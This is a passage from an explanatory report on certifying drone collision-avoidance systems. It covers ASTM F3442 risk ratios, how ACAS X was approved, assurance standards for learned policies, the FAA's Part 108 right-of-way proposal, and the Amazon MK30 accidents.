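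If a set of encounters would lead to 40 near mid-air collisions (NMACs) without avoidance, the system may have at most 7 against aircraft with ADS-B, or 12 against aircraft without it. The 2020 edition set the limit at 0.30 for aircraft that send out no signal and 0.18 for aircraft with either ADS-B or a transponder, an older device that answers radar. The 2023 edition moved aircraft with only a transponder to the 0.30 limit.

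Testing limits of this size takes far fewer simulations than testing a collision rate. Suppose a developer simulates only encounters that would end in an NMAC without the system. A system with a true risk ratio of 0.30 would avoid an NMAC in all of nine such encounters with a probability of 0.7⁹, or 4%, so nine encounters without an NMAC are enough to show with 95% confidence that the ratio is below 0.30. Showing that it is below 0.18 takes 16 encounters.

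But that test would miss every induced NMAC, because those happen in encounters that would have been harmless without the system. F3442 therefore requires a statistically significant number of encounters with realistic speeds, climb rates and geometries for the airspace in question, and the regulator must accept the choice. Developers who rely on simulation must back it up with a sample of physical tests. The standard refers them to a public collection of encounter models. A team with a learned policy might be tempted to train it on the same model that later generates the test, and the resulting ratio would then be a poor guide to how the policy performs in traffic that the model doesn't cover.

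The ratios also assume that the equipment works, and F3442 limits failures separately. The avoidance function must fail less than once per 100 flight hours in low-risk airspace and less than once per 1,000 in medium-risk airspace. Undetected faults that lead to a dangerous manoeuvre must be ten times rarer than these failures. The 2020 edition required them to be 100 times rarer.

A network that turns towards an intruder, like the ones Bak and Tran examined, would probably not count as faulty, because the software is doing what its training produced. The mistake would show up only in the risk ratio, provided the test encounters included a situation that triggers it.

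### Is a ratio of 0.30 safe enough?

Underhill and colleagues conclude that a drone meeting the 0.30 limit is at least as safe to encounter as another crewed aircraft whose pilot is keeping a lookout. They multiply each NMAC risk ratio by the probability of contact given an NMAC:

- For a drone and a crewed aircraft, 0.30 × 0.0006 to 0.001 gives 0.00018 to 0.0003.
- For two crewed aircraft whose pilots rely on their eyes, 0.004 to 0.24 × 0.025 gives 0.0001 to 0.006.

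The drone's result is near the safe end of the pilots' range, although pilots at their best do better. The result is this good because the drone is small. Its permitted NMAC risk ratio of 0.30 is worse than any value in the pilots' range, but a small aircraft is much less likely to hit anything once it is inside the cylinder. The comparison therefore depends heavily on a conversion factor that describes aircraft making no attempt to avoid each other.

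A risk ratio also puts no limit on the number of collisions, which grows with the number of encounters. The current edition of the standard, ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025), assumes that encounters with small crewed aircraft happen no more than once in four days on average. If a drone has that many, about 91 a year, and 4% would lead to an NMAC without avoidance, then at a risk ratio of 0.30 it has about 1.1 NMACs a year. At 0.001 collisions per NMAC, it collides once in roughly 900 years, and a fleet of 1,000 such drones has about one collision with a crewed aircraft every year. The 4% is only an illustration, and a regulator needs the real figure to convert a risk ratio of 0.30 into an accident rate.

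The 2025 edition defines a measure for collisions between two drones, based on the smaller NMAC, but leaves the limits to future work, and it doesn't cover obstacles. It therefore sets no limits for a swarm like reMARL's, which has to avoid both drones and obstacles. ASTM began another revision in July 2025. The plan, *Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025), includes a review of the risk ratios and some treatment of ground obstacles. The studies listed for the review include the one by Underhill and colleagues, who suggest that better estimates of what pilots can see might justify looser limits.

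### How ACAS X won acceptance

ACAS X is the best precedent for getting an optimised policy approved. Its first European approval came about 15 years after FAA support began. According to Katz and colleagues, its developers had to satisfy measures of safety, operational suitability and pilot acceptance. For safety, they could use the risk ratio, which regulators already accepted internationally. The main measure of suitability was how often the system alerted in encounters that were not dangerous.

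After the developers, regulators and airlines' representatives agreed on the logic, RTCA and EUROCAE published it, including its tables, as a standard that manufacturers build their equipment to. The logic therefore needs only one long safety assessment, after which a regulator only has to check that each manufacturer's equipment reproduces the logic. F3442 refers to ACAS sXu, the version for small drones, as an intended reference design.

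Some of this would work for a neural network. Its developers can freeze the weights after training, run the network through millions of encounters and install identical copies on every aircraft. But ACAS X could be compared with its predecessor, TCAS, which had been in service for decades, and there is no such baseline for drone swarms. Odd behaviour is also harder to explain in a network. When ACAS X picks a strange action, engineers know it is the best one under their model, so they can look for the error in the model or the penalties. A network may pick a strange action because its training went wrong. Cone and colleagues trained three networks with identical penalties and got very different alert rates.

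No approved collision avoidance system is known to use a policy learned end to end. The ACAS Xu neural networks often used in verification research are not part of the published standard.

### Standards for software that nobody wrote line by line

Aviation software normally has to follow DO-178C, a standard under which engineers trace every piece of code to a written requirement and test the code against it. Engineers cannot do this for the weights of a neural network, because no single weight has a purpose that anyone could write down.

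One solution is to leave the network unverified and limit what it can do. ASTM's standard practice for this is F3269, whose 2021 edition is titled *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems Containing Complex Functions Using Run-Time Assurance*. A "complex function" is anything too complicated to verify by the usual methods, such as a learned policy. The practice makes the backup-controller design the basis of a certification argument, and it currently looks like the most practical route for a learned policy. The software that switches to the backup can react only to what the sensors detect, so the sensors need as much scrutiny as the backup.

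The alternative is to set requirements for the learning itself. Under what the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls learning assurance, developers have to show that their data are complete and representative, that training was sound, and that the network performs as well on unfamiliar data as on its training data. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) covers supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which it finds patterns in unlabelled data. It leaves reinforcement learning to a later edition. SAE International and EUROCAE, which are jointly writing a process standard numbered ARP6983 and ED-324, planned to limit the first edition to supervised learning that ends before the system enters service.

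Reinforcement learning is difficult to fit into these documents because it has no fixed dataset to inspect. The policy generates data by flying in the simulator, and the data change whenever the policy does. An assessor would have to examine the simulator instead, including its collision threshold, action limits, reward and intruder aircraft. Written guidance on how to judge those choices would be more useful to developers than another verification benchmark. Until it exists, they have to negotiate with the regulator case by case.

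### Part 108 and the right of way

In the United States, companies that fly drones beyond the operator's sight have needed individual permission. Amazon, for example, makes deliveries under an exemption from the ordinary rules. The FAA wants to replace such exemptions with a general regulation, Part 108, which it proposed on 7 August 2025. By law, it must issue the final rule within 16 months of that date, by 7 December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the White House Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs was still reviewing the rule, as it had been since 10 July.

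The proposal would change who has to give way. As FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) explains, a Part 108 drone would have the right of way over crewed aircraft, with four exceptions. The drone would have to yield:

- if the crewed aircraft is broadcasting its position, through ADS-B or an approved alternative
- in Class B or C airspace, which surrounds the busier airports
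- if the crewed aircraft is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport
- over the most densely populated areas, which the FAA calls Category 5

Drones would need equipment to detect non-broadcasting aircraft only in Class B and C airspace and over Category 5 areas. Over farmland, a crop duster without ADS-B would have to keep out of the way of a delivery drone that may have no means of detecting it.

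More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the proposal discussed right of way. Critics wrote that rules that vary from place to place would confuse pilots, and that crewed aircraft can't realistically yield to drones. The small size of drones supports the second objection. A drone 1 metre wide looks about a ninth as wide as the full moon from 1 kilometre away, and if the two aircraft close at 60 metres per second, the pilot has 17 seconds to spot it and turn. Underhill and colleagues also warn that the crew may be unable to see a small drone in time.

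Other commenters criticized the detection requirement, saying it was prohibitively expensive and not proven to make flying safer. Many wanted all crewed aircraft at low altitude to broadcast their positions instead, and some called this the only workable way to prevent collisions. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B below 500 feet but decided against it because of the cost to pilots. A smaller group opposed any new equipment for crewed aircraft, arguing that the drone industry, as the newcomer, should pay to fit its own aircraft with sensors. The FAA remarks that this group did not address the practical problems others had raised.

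In January 2026 the FAA reopened the comment period for two weeks, mainly to ask about cheaper, portable alternatives to ADS-B. One question was whether these devices can warn the pilot when they stop working. The warning matters because the right of way would depend on the broadcast. If a device fails without warning, the pilot still expects the drone to yield, but the drone receives no signal and flies on.

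Universal broadcasting has the strongest safety case of these options because it gives a drone the intruder's position at long range, so the drone doesn't have to find a distant aircraft in a camera image. In tests by Xu and colleagues, missed detections did more harm than any other disturbance. But broadcasting cannot replace onboard sensors if a single failed device can make an aircraft invisible. GAO cites an FAA forecast of 1.18 million commercial drones in the United States by 2029. Ryan reports that GAO's auditors found gaps in the FAA's plans for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

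The rule will also affect how developers should train their policies. If most intruders in the simulator obey the right of way, a policy may learn to hold its course against an aircraft that is supposed to yield. It could then hit an aircraft whose pilot hasn't seen it. Developers can prevent this by including intruders that never react.

### Two drones and a crane

The accidents with the most public detail all involve Amazon's MK30, a delivery drone weighing about 83 pounds. On 1 October 2025, two MK30s hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, about nine minutes apart, but nobody was hurt.

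NTSB Reports (2025), an independent database of National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) records, includes the investigators' factual report on the first collision. Amazon's ground crews scanned the area from rooftops twice a day, in the morning and around midday. That day they did the first scan at about 6:58 and found no obstacles. Workers raised the crane between 7:30 and 8:00. At 9:49, in calm air with 10 miles' visibility, the first drone hit the crane's boom while flying a route planned at about 200 feet above the ground. The crane operator stopped work and was assessing the damage when the second drone arrived.

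The scanning procedure left about five hours when nobody was looking for new obstacles. That explains why the crane was missing from the drones' plans, but not why the drones failed to avoid it in flight. The NTSB's factual report gives no probable cause. Amazon's reliance on rooftop scans suggests that the drones could not reliably detect every obstacle themselves. DroneDJ's *Amazon drone crash reignites safety, regulation questions* reports that deliveries resumed two days after the collisions.

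The times and distances in the report imply that the first drone averaged at least 20 metres per second. At that speed, it would have had to detect a thin lattice boom from at least 200 metres away to have ten seconds' warning.

The second collision illustrates why failures in a fleet are rarely independent. The NTSB Reports record of the second flight describes the same model of aircraft on the same kind of delivery flight as the first, and a gap in a shared plan or a weakness in shared software affects every aircraft that uses it.

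### Rain, a cart and two cables

In December 2024, two MK30s crashed during tests in Oregon. According to DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025), their lidar sensors misread rain as the ground, and the drones switched off their propellers more than 200 feet up. The NTSB found that a software update had made the sensors more sensitive to rain. No avoidance policy could have prevented these crashes, because the drones had already registered a landing.

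A test in Pendleton, Oregon, in February 2025 is more relevant to collision avoidance. Amazon's staff deliberately put a cart in the delivery area, then flew another drone above an MK30 hovering there. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) says the MK30 detected the other drone, descended to avoid it and hit the cart. The MK30 came to rest on the ground, then rose again without a command, began to oscillate and crashed. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the aircraft's failure to stay clear of an obstacle.

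The avoidance system had resolved one conflict by creating another, as in an induced NMAC. Tests with only one hazard at a time can't reveal this kind of failure, and it would not have counted under F3442, which covers only conflicts with crewed aircraft.

Cables caused two further accidents. In Waco, Texas, an MK30 clipped an internet cable while climbing. FLYING Magazine's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the FAA opened an investigation but the NTSB did not. On 20 November 2026, another MK30 struck a power line in Michigan after a delivery, lost control and hit a garage. *Amazon Drone Damages Michigan Resident’s Garage* (Daleo, 2026) reports structural damage but no injuries. Both agencies are investigating, according to Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans*. Cables are an obvious weak point for any policy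 that receives simplified sensor data. For example, a cable could easily fit between the directions that NavRL++ measures, so it is worth testing with very thin obstacles, as Hong and colleagues did.

These accidents show that the aircraft's sensors, maps and ground procedures can fail before the quality of the steering rule matters. The published findings don't describe the MK30's avoidance software, so it is not publicly known whether a learned component contributed to any of the accidents, and they do not count as evidence against learned policies.

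None of these accidents was a collision between two aircraft in flight. Delivery drones from different companies already share airspace over Dallas, where an automated traffic-management service coordinates their flights. sUAS News' *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (2026), a press release from one of the operators, reports nearly 10,000 overlapping flights a month. That is encouraging for the earlier layers of separation, but the figure does not show how often two drones came close enough to need last-minute avoidance, or how well they would avoid each other if the service failed.
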